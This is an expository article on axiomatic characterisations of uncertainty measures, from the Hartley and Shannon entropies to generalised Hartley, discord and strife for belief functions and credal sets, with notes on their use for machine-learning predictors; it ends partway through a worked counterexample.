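# Axioms for Uncertainty Measures on Belief Functions and Credal Sets, and Their Use for Machine-Learning Predictors

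## What are belief functions and credal sets, and what does an uncertainty measure measure?

Belief functions and credal sets describe uncertainty mathematically without settling on a single probability distribution. A belief function is built from weights on sets of outcomes rather than on single outcomes. A credal set is a collection of probability distributions, any of which may be the right one. Belief functions go back to the upper and lower probabilities that the statistician Arthur Dempster introduced in the 1960s and to a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. Shafer recounts this history in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016). The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s for reasoning with sets of distributions. An uncertainty measure summarizes a belief function or credal set as one number, as Shannon entropy does for an ordinary probability distribution. Researchers have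 disagreed since the 1980s about which measure is right, and have mostly tried to settle this with axioms.

Ordinary probability often requires more precise numbers than the available evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of estimating the chance that the global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, where it is hard to justify answering 0.75 rather than 0.75001. A single distribution also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at one half.

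### Masses, beliefs and plausibilities

Let X be a finite set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m gives each non-empty subset of X a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The weight m(A) is the part of the evidence that supports "the outcome is in A" and nothing more specific. In *Introduction to belief functions*, Pichon (2025) compares evidence to a coded message. The receiver knows the probability of each code but not which one the sender used, and m(A) is the total probability of the codes under which the message decodes to "the outcome is in A".

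An example in Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) has three murder suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness reports seeing a man, but there is a 20% chance that the witness was drunk. The set {Peter, John} therefore gets mass 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to the set of all three, since a drunk witness's testimony rules nobody out. A probability distribution would have to divide the 0.8 between Peter and John, and the testimony gives no basis for doing so.

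Two functions follow from the masses. The belief in an event A is the total mass of the sets that lie inside A, and the plausibility of A is the total mass of the sets that overlap A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

The belief Bel(A) is the total weight of the evidence that implies A, and the plausibility Pl(A) is the total weight of the evidence that does not contradict A. Since Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), either function determines the other.

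The running example has three outcomes, x1, x2 and x3, with mass 0.5 on {x1, x2} and mass 0.5 on {x3}. It represents drawing a ball from an urn in which half the balls are blue (x3) and the rest are red (x1) or green (x2) in an unknown proportion.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {x2} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {x3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {x1, x2} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {x1, x3} | 0.5 | 1 |
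| {x2, x3} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 1 | 1 |

Belief does not add up the way probability does. The beliefs in red and in green are both 0, but the belief in "red or green" is 0.5.

### From belief functions to credal sets

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions on X. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Every belief function determines a credal set, which contains all distributions p with p(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A. The belief in an event is then its lower probability, and the plausibility is its upper probability.

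In the urn, the constraints force p(x3) = 0.5 and p(x1) + p(x2) = 0.5, so the credal set consists of the distributions (t, 0.5 − t, 0.5) with t between 0 and 0.5. This set is a line segment whose ends are the urn with no green balls and the urn with no red ones. Dempster proved that a distribution belongs to such a credal set exactly when it can be obtained by dividing the mass of each set among that set's elements. Here the only mass to divide is the 0.5 on {x1, x2}, and t is the part that goes to x1. Harmanec uses Dempster's theorem in *Toward a Characterization of Uncertainty Measure for the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), an online copy of a 1995 conference paper.

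This reading, the lower-probability model, is one of five interpretations that Smets (2000) counted under the name Dempster–Shafer theory. Others treat a belief value as the strength of someone's opinion, with no unknown true distribution behind it. A researcher who takes that view has little reason to accept an axiom justified by the credal set.

The masses are recoverable from the beliefs. For any lower probability, written μ here, the Möbius inverse is the set of weights

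m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| μ(B) over all B ⊆ A,

where |A∖B| is the number of elements of A that are not in B. Applied to the table above, the formula gives 0.5 for {x1, x2}, 0.5 for {x3} and 0 for everything else. The whole set, for instance, gets 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (0 + 0 + 0.5) = 0. A lower probability is a belief function exactly when none of these weights is negative.

Even simple information can produce negative Möbius weights. Suppose we know only that none of three outcomes has a probability above one half. Each single outcome then has lower probability 0, each pair has lower probability 0.5, and the Möbius weight of the whole set is 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5, so no mass function produces this credal set.

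Its lower probability does have a weaker property, 2-monotonicity, that many results depend on. A lower probability is 2-monotone if, for any two events, the sum of their values is at most the value of their union plus the value of their intersection. Every belief function is 2-monotone. So are the lower probabilities that come from probability intervals, one of several special cases listed in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (Vu, Destercke and Pichon, 2026).

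Some credal sets lack even this property. *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets* (Bronevich and Rozenberg, 2021) gives an example that amounts to two fair coins with an unknown connection, which may always agree, always disagree, or do anything in between. "The first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" each have lower probability 0.5, for a total of 1. "At least one lands heads" has lower probability 0.5, because the coins may always agree, and "both land heads" has lower probability 0, because they may always disagree, for a total of only 0.5. Every set of three outcomes has Möbius weight −0.5.

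A credal set can also fall outside the theory of belief functions even when all its Möbius weights are non-negative. Suppose two forecasters give the distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the credal set consists of all mixtures of the two. Its lower probabilities form a belief function, with masses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on the single outcomes, 0.1 on {x1, x2} and 0.3 on {x1, x3}. But the distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) satisfies all these lower bounds and is not a mixture of the two forecasts, so the belief function's credal set is larger than the original one. A belief function can only limit the probabilities of events, so with three outcomes the edges of its credal set can run in only three directions. Most convex shapes have edges in other directions, so most credal sets do not come from a belief function.

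### Conflict and non-specificity

A fair coin and a coin about which nothing is known are both hard to predict, but for different reasons. For the fair coin, the mass function puts 0.5 on {heads} and 0.5 on {tails}, and the credal set contains one distribution. For the unknown coin, the mass function puts all the mass on {heads, tails}, and the credal set contains every distribution, from certain heads to certain tails.

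The fair coin's uncertainty is conflict, because probability is spread over outcomes that exclude each other. The unknown coin's uncertainty is non-specificity, because nothing determines which distribution holds. In *Measures of Uncertainty and Information*, Harmanec (1999) describes conflict as disagreement within the evidence, which grows as the opposing pieces increase in number and become closer in strength. Non-specificity grows with the number of alternatives that the evidence does not distinguish.

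In one common interpretation, which Manchingal takes from the statistician Peter Walley, the belief in an event is the highest price a person will pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens. That person will pay up to 0.5 for a ticket on heads with the fair coin, but nothing for a ticket on either side of the unknown coin. Further tosses of the unknown coin gradually reveal its bias and so shrink its credal set, while the fair coin stays just as unpredictable however often it is tossed.

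The urn has both conflict and non-specificity. The conflict is between blue and not-blue, which have known and equal odds. The non-specificity is within the not-blue half, where the available information doesn't distinguish red from green.

A measure can count conflict alone, non-specificity alone, or both together as total uncertainty. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out that no single number comes with a credal set, because different summaries capture different aspects of it. In a 1999 survey, Harmanec doubts that conflict and non-specificity measure the same thing as the total. Harmanec argues that whether the uncertainty comes from imprecise or discordant information is irrelevant to someone who has to choose a coding scheme for messages. On that view, the total is a fact about the system of interest, while conflict and non-specificity describe the quality of the evidence.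 If so, there is no reason to expect all three numbers to obey the same rules. The usual convention gives both the fair coin and the unknown coin one bit of total uncertainty, so the total cannot distinguish them.

### What an axiomatic characterisation is

An axiom for an uncertainty measure is a condition that any acceptable measure should meet. For example, subadditivity requires that the uncertainty about a problem with two parts be no greater than the sum of the uncertainties about the parts. The sum can be greater because considering the parts separately ignores any information about how they depend on each other.

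A list of such conditions does not by itself single out a measure. The conditions may contradict one another, so that no measure meets them, or they may be so weak that many do. A proof that a particular measure meets them all shows that they are consistent and counts in that measure's favour, but other measures may meet them too. The axioms single out one measure only if there is also a uniqueness theorem, a proof that no other measure meets them. This result is called a characterisation of the measure, and anyone who rejects the measure must then reject at least one of the axioms. Shannon entropy for single distributions has theorems of this kind, and so does the Hartley measure, the logarithm of the number of alternatives in a set.

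Harmanec's 1995 paper sets out eight numbered requirements for a measure on belief functions and proves that the largest Shannon entropy found anywhere in the credal set meets all of them. Harmanec writes "I do not know the answer to this question as yet" about whether it is the only measure that does, and the 1999 survey still lists the question as open. Later authors are often less careful, and call a measure axiomatically justified when they mean only that it satisfies a respectable list of axioms. Vu and colleagues are precise in saying that the same measure satisfies "quite a number of axioms", since this doesn't imply that it is the only one that does.

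### How a learned predictor produces these objects

A standard classifier, such as a neural network that sorts images into classes, outputs a single probability distribution over the classes, which cannot represent non-specificity. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) contrast this kind of classifier with learners that output either a probability distribution over distributions or a set of distributions.

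A Bayesian neural network belongs to the first of these groups. Training gives it a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Each setting of the weights predicts a distribution over the classes, so the network yields a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Evidential networks also yield a second-order distribution, but they output its parameters directly in a single pass.

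Credal sets usually come from ensembles, groups of networks trained separately on the same task. The convex hull of the networks' predictions, meaning all mixtures of them, is a credal set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) trains ten Bayesian networks that differ in how widely their weights may vary before training, averages 20 samples from each, and takes the hull of the ten resulting distributions. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) instead records only the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class and includes every distribution within those intervals. This set always contains the hull and can be much bigger, although *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that the two coincide when there are only two classes. They can differ with three classes.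 If the two forecasters above were networks, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would lie within the intervals but outside the hull. The same uncertainty measure can therefore give different values for the same ensemble, depending on which construction is used.

The same ensemble also serves as a sample from a second-order distribution, where a nine-to-one split between two predictions differs from a five-to-five split. The convex hull is the same for both splits because it depends only on which predictions occur, not on how many members make each one.

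A neural network produces a belief function when it assigns mass to sets of classes. Ten classes have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the number roughly doubles with each added class, so Manchingal's random-set neural network uses only some of them. It keeps the ten single classes and adds a few larger sets, chosen by measuring how much the classes overlap in the training data. In some of the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, it used 20 of the 1,013 possible larger sets. For an image that might show a cat or a dog, the network can then assign mass to {cat, dog} without dividing it between the two.

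Machine-learning researchers call the two kinds of uncertainty aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain if the true distribution were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Shaker and Hüllermeier see conflict and non-specificity as in "direct correspondence" with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for uncertainty in machine learning, treats the two pairs of terms as synonyms.

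The correspondence holds only as far as the predictor's output reflects what the predictor has learned. Conflict and non-specificity are properties of the mass function or credal set, while "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe the source of the uncertainty. If a single network trained on almost no data outputs (0.5, 0.5), that output has maximal conflict and no non-specificity. All of its uncertainty therefore counts as aleatoric under the correspondence, even if more training data would have shown that the first class is nearly certain.

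## Which axioms single out the Hartley measure and Shannon entropy?

Researchers on belief functions tried to prove uniqueness theorems like those for the Hartley measure and Shannon entropy. These two measures apply to opposite extremes of mass function. The Hartley measure, log|A|, applies when all the mass lies on one set A, and Shannon entropy applies when all the mass lies on single outcomes, which makes the mass function an ordinary probability distribution.

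### Sets and the Hartley measure

The engineer Ralph Hartley proposed the logarithm in *Transmission of Information* (1928) as a measure of information based on physical rather than psychological considerations. *Information*, an article in Plus magazine, illustrates the idea with two machines. One prints four-symbol strings from a two-symbol alphabet, the other prints two-symbol strings from a four-symbol alphabet, and each can produce 16 different strings. If only the number of possible strings matters, both outputs carry the same amount of information.

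Bronevich and Rozenberg give four axioms for a measure H on finite non-empty sets:

- H(A) = 0 exactly when A has one element.
- Monotonicity: if A lies inside B, then H(A) ≤ H(B).
- Label independence: renaming the elements of a set does not change its uncertainty.
- Additivity: H(A × B) = H(A) + H(B), where A × B is the set of all pairs with one element from A and one from B.

Additivity applies when two pieces of information are unrelated. If a car is one of 4 models and comes in one of 8 colours, with no restriction on the combinations, there are 32 possibilities, and the 2 bits for the model and 3 bits for the colour add up to 5 bits. The four axioms imply that H(A) = c log|A| for some c > 0. Setting H to 1 for a set of two alternatives makes the unit the bit and the logarithm base 2.

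The proof uses label independence to write H as a function f of the number of elements. Additivity becomes f(nm) = f(n) + f(m), and monotonicity means that f never decreases. With f(2) = 1, we can estimate f(3) by comparing powers of 3 with powers of 2. Since 3⁵ = 243 lies between 2⁷ = 128 and 2⁸ = 256, 5f(3) must lie between 7 and 8, so f(3) is between 1.4 and 1.6. Higher powers narrow the range. For example, 3¹⁰⁰ lies between 2¹⁵⁸ and 2¹⁵⁹, so f(3) is between 1.58 and 1.59. For any n and k, there is an m with 2^m ≤ n^k < 2^(m+1). Both f(n) and log₂ n then lie between m/k and (m+1)/k, so they differ by at most 1/k. Since k can be as large as we like, f(n) = log₂ n.

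Harmanec credits this theorem to Alfréd Rényi. In *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, Rényi proves a related lemma that replaces monotonicity with the condition that f(n+1) − f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Paul Erdős had first proved it in a more complicated way. Rényi picks any number N > 1 and subtracts a multiple of the logarithm from f, leaving an additive function g with g(N) = 0. He then starts from a large n, rounds down to a multiple of N, divides by N, and repeats. Dividing by N does not change g, and each rounding changes it by the sum of fewer than N differences g(k+1) − g(k), which shrink to zero as k grows. It takes about log n / log N rounds to get below N, so g(n) becomes negligible compared with log n. The ratio f(n)/log n therefore approaches f(N)/log N. Since N was arbitrary, f(N)/log N is the same constant for every N.

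Additivity alone does not require the measure to be a logarithm. The number of prime factors of |A|, counted with repetition, is also additive, but it would give 8 alternatives an uncertainty of 3 and 7 alternatives an uncertainty of 1. The measure |A| − 1 meets the other three axioms but is not additive.

Subadditivity does not need a separate axiom here. A set of pairs always lies inside the product of its two projections, so its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs. For example, a connection between model and colour can only rule out combinations.

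### The chain rule and Shannon entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon set three requirements for a measure H(p₁, …, pₙ) of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It should be continuous, increase with the number of outcomes when they are equally likely, and obey what is now called the chain rule. Under this rule, if a choice is made in steps, its uncertainty is the sum of the uncertainties of the steps, each weighted by the probability of reaching it.

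Suppose we learn that the urn from the running example holds equal numbers of red and green balls, so that the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. "Blue or not?" is a one-bit question. Half the time the answer leaves a further one-bit question, "red or green?". The total is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. For two variables the rule reads H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Shannon proved that only one formula meets the three requirements, up to a positive constant K that sets the unit:

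H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a proof that builds on Rényi's lemma. Let f(n) be the uncertainty of n equally likely outcomes. Dividing nm outcomes into m groups of n and applying the chain rule gives f(nm) = f(n) + f(m). Continuity makes the steps f(n+1) − f(n) shrink to zero, so f is a logarithm. (Shannon's second requirement would give the same result through the monotone version of the lemma.)

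Grouping equally likely outcomes gives the entropy of unequal probabilities. If two of three equally likely outcomes form a group, the chain rule gives log₂ 3 = H(⅓, ⅔) + ⅔ × 1, so H(⅓, ⅔) is about 0.918 bits. The same calculation works for any two rational probabilities that sum to 1, and continuity extends it to irrational probabilities. Splitting off one outcome at a time then extends the formula from two outcomes to any number.

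Bronevich and Rozenberg use a longer list of axioms, which later became the model for axioms on belief functions. Besides the chain rule and zero uncertainty for a certain outcome, it contains symmetry (relabelling outcomes changes nothing), expansibility (adding an outcome of probability zero changes nothing) and subadditivity, H(X,Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y). A normalisation condition sets the uncertainty of a fair coin toss to one bit.

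Some of these axioms follow from the others. Leinster (2017) points out in *Functional Equations II* that the proof from the general chain rule does not use symmetry. Dmitry Faddeev assumed symmetry in his well-known version of the theorem, but Leinster thinks he did so only because he started from a special case of the chain rule, in which a single outcome splits in two.

According to *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (Csiszár, 2008), continuity in Faddeev's axioms can be replaced by the weaker requirement that the measure be bounded, but not by the requirement that it be non-negative.

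### Why additivity over independent parts is too weak

Additivity over independent parts looks more obvious than the chain rule, from which it follows. Rényi showed that it cannot take the chain rule's place. For any positive α other than 1, the Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

H_α is additive. If two parts are independent, each joint probability is a product, so the sum of the powers is also a product and its logarithm is a sum. H_α is also symmetric and continuous, and it gives a fair coin one bit. It approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1, and the Hartley measure of the set of outcomes with non-zero probability, often called Hartley entropy, as α approaches 0. As α grows without limit, H_α approaches a value that depends only on the largest probability. Weighted averages of these entropies are additive too.

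Subadditivity rules out every member of the family except those of order 0 and 1, as Csiszár notes. Order 2, for example, violates it when two components of a machine each have a 20% chance of failing but never fail together. The probability that both work is then 0.6, and the probability of each of the two possible failures is 0.2.

| Measure, in bits | Urn (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | Sum for the two components | The pair |
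|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley (order 0) | 1.585 | 2.000 | 1.585 |
| Shannon (order 1) | 1.500 | 1.444 | 1.371 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.415 | 1.113 | 1.184 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 1.000 | 0.644 | 0.737 |

In the last two rows, the pair is more uncertain than its parts combined. By these measures, someone who knows that the failures exclude each other is more uncertain than someone who treats them as independent.

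A measure can also be subadditive without being additive. For example, the quadratic entropy 1 − Σ pᵢ² gives one fair coin 0.5 and two independent fair coins 0.75, less than the 1 that additivity requires.

### What remains without the chain rule

Aczél, Forte and Ng (1974), in *Why the Shannon and Hartley entropies are ‘natural’*, kept additivity and subadditivity but did without the chain rule. They proved that symmetry, expansibility, additivity and subadditivity leave only the measures

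a H + b H₀, with a, b ≥ 0,

where H is Shannon entropy and H₀ is Hartley entropy. Csiszár calls this the "intuitively most appealing" of the axiomatic results. It requires no continuity assumption.

The proof in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* starts with the uncertainty F(x) of two outcomes with probabilities x and 1 − x. Applying subadditivity to suitable joint distributions shows that F is concave and continuous between 0 and 1. The proof then derives most of the chain rule, which is not assumed as an axiom. When an outcome of probability p splits into parts with shares q and 1 − q, the total uncertainty equals p F(q) plus a term that does not depend on q. Three outcomes can be split in more than one order, and requiring the results to agree leads to the equation x(1 − x)F″(x) = −c. Its solution is F(x) = c H(x, 1 − x) + C for every x strictly between 0 and 1.

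The constant C is the Hartley part. Additivity and expansibility make F(0) = 0, so if C is positive, the uncertainty jumps as soon as a second outcome becomes possible, however improbable. A coin that lands tails once in a million tosses has about 0.00002 bits of Shannon entropy but one full bit of Hartley entropy, the same as a fair coin.

Continuity for two outcomes rules out this jump and leaves only Shannon entropy. It is enough to require that uncertainty approach zero as one of two outcomes becomes certain. The chain rule also excludes the Hartley part. For the urn, Hartley entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, but asking first about blue and then about red or green gives 1.5 bits. Bronevich and Rozenberg's list contains both subadditivity and the chain rule, so it needs no continuity axiom.

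Requiring subadditivity even when a third variable is known also removes the Hartley part. Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, credits this observation to Forte. Suppose a switch has two positions. In one position, each of two lamps may be on or off, and in the other both lamps are off. There are five possible states, but only three for the switch together with either one of the lamps. Subtracting the one bit for the switch leaves log₂ 5 − 1 = 1.32 bits for the two lamps together and log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.58 bits for each lamp separately. Hartley entropy fails the condition because 1.32 is more than twice 0.58.

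Weaker forms of subadditivity can still single out Shannon and Hartley entropy. In *Lossless Source Coding with Marginal Distribution Constraint*, Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026) assume additivity and monotonicity under mapping, the axiom that merging or relabelling outcomes never raises uncertainty. In place of full subadditivity, they require either that the uncertainty of a pair be at most twice that of its more uncertain member, or that subadditivity hold for variables that all have the same distribution. Under either condition, the only measures that qualify are combinations of Shannon and Hartley entropy. Order 2 still fails in the machine example because the two components have the same distribution, so the pair violates both weaker conditions.

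### What the axioms were for

Shannon studied communication, where a message is one selection from a set of possible messages and its meaning is irrelevant to the engineer. Messages consist of parts, such as the letters of a text, and a sender can encode the parts separately or together. In this setting, additivity means that two punched cards can store twice as much as one, and expansibility means that a symbol that is never sent needs no code. The chain rule means that a sender can transmit one part of a message and then whatever remains uncertain about the rest. Subadditivity reflects how a code for whole messages can exploit connections between letters that a letter-by-letter code ignores. Shannon estimated that such connections, over distances of up to about eight letters, make ordinary English roughly 50% redundant.

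A fixed-length code that never fails must have a codeword for every possible message, however rare, so it needs about H₀ bits, the Hartley entropy. If the sender may use longer codewords for rarer messages, or accept a very small chance of error, long messages need only about H bits per symbol, where H is the Shannon entropy. Shannon proved that for most purposes one can treat the long sequences of N symbols as though there were only 2^(HN) of them, all equally likely.

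Shannon considered theorems about the uses of entropy more important than the axioms. He wrote that the uniqueness theorem is "in no way necessary for the present theory" and serves mainly to make the definition plausible. Csiszár agrees that theorems about an information measure's uses are what justify it. By that standard, a measure can be useful without being subadditive. Rényi entropies, for example, are not subadditive but have applications in cryptography and the theory of random search.

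Even expansibility can be wrong outside communication. Aczél gives an example from economics, where the entropy formula measures how equally wealth is divided and each pᵢ is one group's share. Adding a group that owns nothing makes the division less equal, but expansibility requires the measure to stay the same.

Aczél also describes a derivation of Shannon's formula that doesn't involve joint messages. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to more than two possible events and receives a payment that depends only on the probability given to the event that happens. If honest probabilities always give the highest expected payment, the payment must be a log q + b, where q is that probability and a ≥ 0. With a = 1 and b = 0, an honest forecaster's expected payment is minus the Shannon entropy.

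## Why did the first measures for belief functions fail?

A mass function can put weight on sets of different sizes at once, so neither the Hartley measure nor Shannon entropy applies to it directly. From the early 1980s, researchers tried to generalise the Hartley measure into a measure of non-specificity and Shannon entropy into a measure of conflict. They planned to add the two to get total uncertainty. They agreed on a measure of non-specificity within a few years, but never found a measure of conflict that satisfied them.

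### The generalised Hartley measure

In the mid-1980s Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed averaging the Hartley measure over the sets that carry mass:

GH(m) = Σ m(A) log₂|A|

This is the generalised Hartley measure, GH. It extends a measure that Higashi and Klir defined for possibility theory, in which all the sets that carry mass are nested. For the urn, half the mass is on a set of two colours and half is on blue alone, so GH is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 1 = 0.5 bits.

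GH equals log₂|A| when all the mass lies on A, and it is zero for every probability distribution. Moving mass from a set to a larger set that contains it raises GH. GH is also subadditive, because the Hartley measure is subadditive and averaging over the sets that carry mass preserves the inequality.

Rival measures lacked some of these properties. Ronald Yager had proposed 1 − Σ m(A)/|A|, which is not additive. It gives 0.5 for total ignorance about one yes-or-no question, but 0.75 instead of 1 for total ignorance about two unrelated ones. In 1987 Arthur Ramer proved that GH is the only measure that meets a suitable list of axioms. Abellán and Moral (1999), in *Completing a Total Uncertainty Measure in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe GH as "well accepted until now".

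### Four measures of conflict

Shannon entropy was harder to generalise. Klir (1999), in *Uncertainty and Information Measures for Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that the search started from a particular way of reading the formula. Under a probability distribution, everything that does not support an outcome x conflicts with it, so the amount of conflict with x is c(x) = 1 − p(x). Shannon entropy is then the average of −log₂[1 − c(x)], which is conflict on a logarithmic scale. The same formula works for a mass function if we can say how much of the mass conflicts with each set A:

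Conflict(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂[1 − c(A)]

Two single outcomes are either the same or mutually exclusive, but two sets can also partly overlap, or one can contain the other. The four main proposals differ only in how they count these cases.

Ulrich Höhle's measure of 1982, called confusion, treats all mass on sets that do not lie inside A as conflicting with A. The remaining mass is the belief in A, so

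Confusion(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ Bel(A)

Confusion counts too much as conflict. Suppose there are four outcomes and each of the six possible pairs has mass 1/6. The pairs {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} can both be right, since both contain x1, but confusion treats them as completely opposed. Each pair has belief 1/6, so confusion is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, which exceeds the maximum entropy of a probability distribution on four outcomes, 2 bits.

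Yager's dissonance (1983) counts only mass on sets that have no element in common with A, which replaces belief with plausibility:

Dissonance(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ Pl(A)

Now the conflict can be too small. With three outcomes and mass 1/3 on each pair, any two pairs share an outcome. Every pair therefore has plausibility 1, and dissonance is zero. Yet no outcome belongs to all three pairs, so the three pieces of evidence cannot all be right. (Harmanec's survey says that dissonance has the wrong range, but that fault belongs to confusion. Dissonance never exceeds log₂|X|.)

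Klir and Ramer judged both measures deficient and in 1990 proposed discord, which counts partial overlap as partial conflict. A set B conflicts with A in proportion to the share of B's elements that lie outside A. This gives c(A) = Σ m(B) |B∖A|/|B|, and therefore

Discord(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ Σ m(B) |A∩B|/|B|

where the inner sum runs over all sets B. In the example with three pairs, half of each pair lies outside each of the others, so c(A) is 1/3 and discord is log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits. Discord always lies between dissonance and confusion, as *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (2011) notes.

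Two years later Klir found a fault in discord too. Klir and Parviz (2013), in *A Note on the Measure of Discord*, an online copy of a 1992 conference paper, consider two claims about the age of someone called Joe. One is that Joe is between 15 and 17, and the other is that Joe is a teenager. Anyone who accepts the first claim must accept the second, so the second does not conflict with the first. But four of the seven teenage years lie outside the range 15 to 17, so discord counts 4/7 of the mass on "teenager" as conflicting with the narrower claim. In the other direction, the narrower claim excludes four ages that "teenager" allows, and discord counts no conflict at all. Klir and Parviz reversed the comparison and called the result strife:

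Strife(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ Σ m(B) |A∩B|/|A|

All four measures equal 1 bit for the urn. The sets {x1, x2} and {x3} each have belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.5. They don't overlap, so the inner sums in discord and strife are also 0.5. Each measure is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, which is the uncertainty about whether the ball is blue. Adding GH gives 1.5 bits, which is also the Shannon entropy of the urn when red and green are equally common.

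The measures give different values when the sets overlap. In the table, "overlapping pairs" means mass 0.5 on {x1, x2} and 0.5 on {x2, x3}. For Joe, the claim "15 to 17" has mass 0.8 and "teenager" has mass 0.2.

| Measure, in bits | Urn | Overlapping pairs | Joe's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 1 | 1 | 0.258 |
| Dissonance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discord | 1 | 0.415 | 0.140 |
| Strife | 1 | 0.415 | 0.176 |

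Introducing strife did not settle whether nested evidence such as Joe's contains any conflict. Dissonance is always zero for nested sets, but Klir and Parviz report that discord and strife can both approach about 0.892 bits for them as the number of outcomes grows. By 1999 Klir no longer considered discord mistaken, but thought it suited a different kind of statement. Strife is for statements that one element of a set is the true one, as with Joe's age, while discord is for statements about all the elements together, such as a list of the languages someone speaks. Exactly one outcome is true in the problems considered here, so strife would be the appropriate choice.

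### The five requirements

Klir and Wierman later set out in a book the properties that they thought any meaningful measure U of total uncertainty should have. Jiroušek and Shenoy (2016), in *Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, summarise them under these names:

- Probability consistency: if all the mass lies on single outcomes, U is their Shannon entropy.
- Set consistency: if all the mass lies on one set A, U is log₂|A|.
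- Range: U lies between 0 and log₂|X|.
- Subadditivity: for a mass function m on pairs, U(m) ≤ U(m₁) + U(m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are its marginals.
- Additivity: U(m) = U(m₁) + U(m₂) if the two variables do not interact.

We find the marginal m₁ by replacing each set of pairs with the set of first values that occur in it and keeping its mass. The variables do not interact if mass lies only on product sets A × B and m(A × B) = m₁(A) m₂(B).

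Probability consistency and set consistency preserve the two classical measures, and the range requirement fixes the scale. Together, these requirements assign the same uncertainty to total ignorance and a uniform distribution, an equality that Jiroušek and Shenoy dispute. The four conflict measures satisfy additivity because the quantity inside each logarithm becomes a product when the variables do not interact, as with the Rényi entropies.

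Subadditivity was the difficult requirement. Harmanec defends it with the same argument used for the classical measures: the marginals leave out the connection between the variables, and losing that knowledge should not make us less uncertain. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl (2025), in *About Twenty-Five Naughty Entropies in Belief Function Theory*, have a more practical reason. They want to measure how much one variable reveals about another by the mutual information, U(m₁) + U(m₂) − U(m), which can be negative without subadditivity.

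Klir and Parviz considered whether subadditivity might be inessential for belief functions, but found no way to justify dropping it. Some later researchers reject it, including Dezert and Tchamova (2022) in *On the Effectiveness of Measures of Uncertainty of Basic Belief Assignments*.

### Why the sums are not subadditive

None of the four conflict measures is subadditive by itself, and Klir came to think that none should be. Klir's example amounts to two switches, each either up or down. One piece of evidence, with mass 0.5, indicates that they are in the same position, and another, also with mass 0.5, indicates that they are in opposite positions. The two corresponding sets of position pairs are disjoint, so there is one bit of conflict. But neither piece of evidence reveals anything about either switch separately, so the marginals represent total ignorance and contain no conflict. Any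 reasonable measure of conflict will therefore be larger for the pair than the sum of its values for the two switches.

Total uncertainty can still be subadditive here. GH is 1 bit for the pair and 1 bit for each switch. Adding conflict to GH gives a total of 2 bits for the pair and 2 bits for the switches added together, because the extra conflict in the pair equals the reduction in non-specificity. A sum of the two measures is subadditive only if this reduction is always at least as large as the extra conflict.

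María Lamata and Serafín Moral first proposed such a sum, GH plus dissonance, in the late 1980s. Klir and Ramer followed with GH plus discord, and Klir and Parviz with GH plus strife. Jiřina Vejnarová showed in 1991 that GH plus discord is not subadditive. Klir and Parviz report that Ramer had also found counterexamples to the subadditivity of GH plus strife.

A mass function from Jiroušek and Kratochvíl's paper defeats both sums, although they devised it as a counterexample to a newer one. We can think of it as evidence about two machine components, each of which may be working or broken:

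- Mass 0.28 supports "both work".
- Mass 0.38 supports "the second works", with no information about the first.
- Mass 0.34 supports "at least one is broken".

For the first component alone, "both work" becomes "it works", and the other two pieces of evidence become uninformative. The marginal for this component therefore has mass 0.28 on "it works" and 0.72 on the set of both possibilities. For the second component, the first two pieces of evidence support "it works", so the corresponding masses are 0.66 and 0.34.

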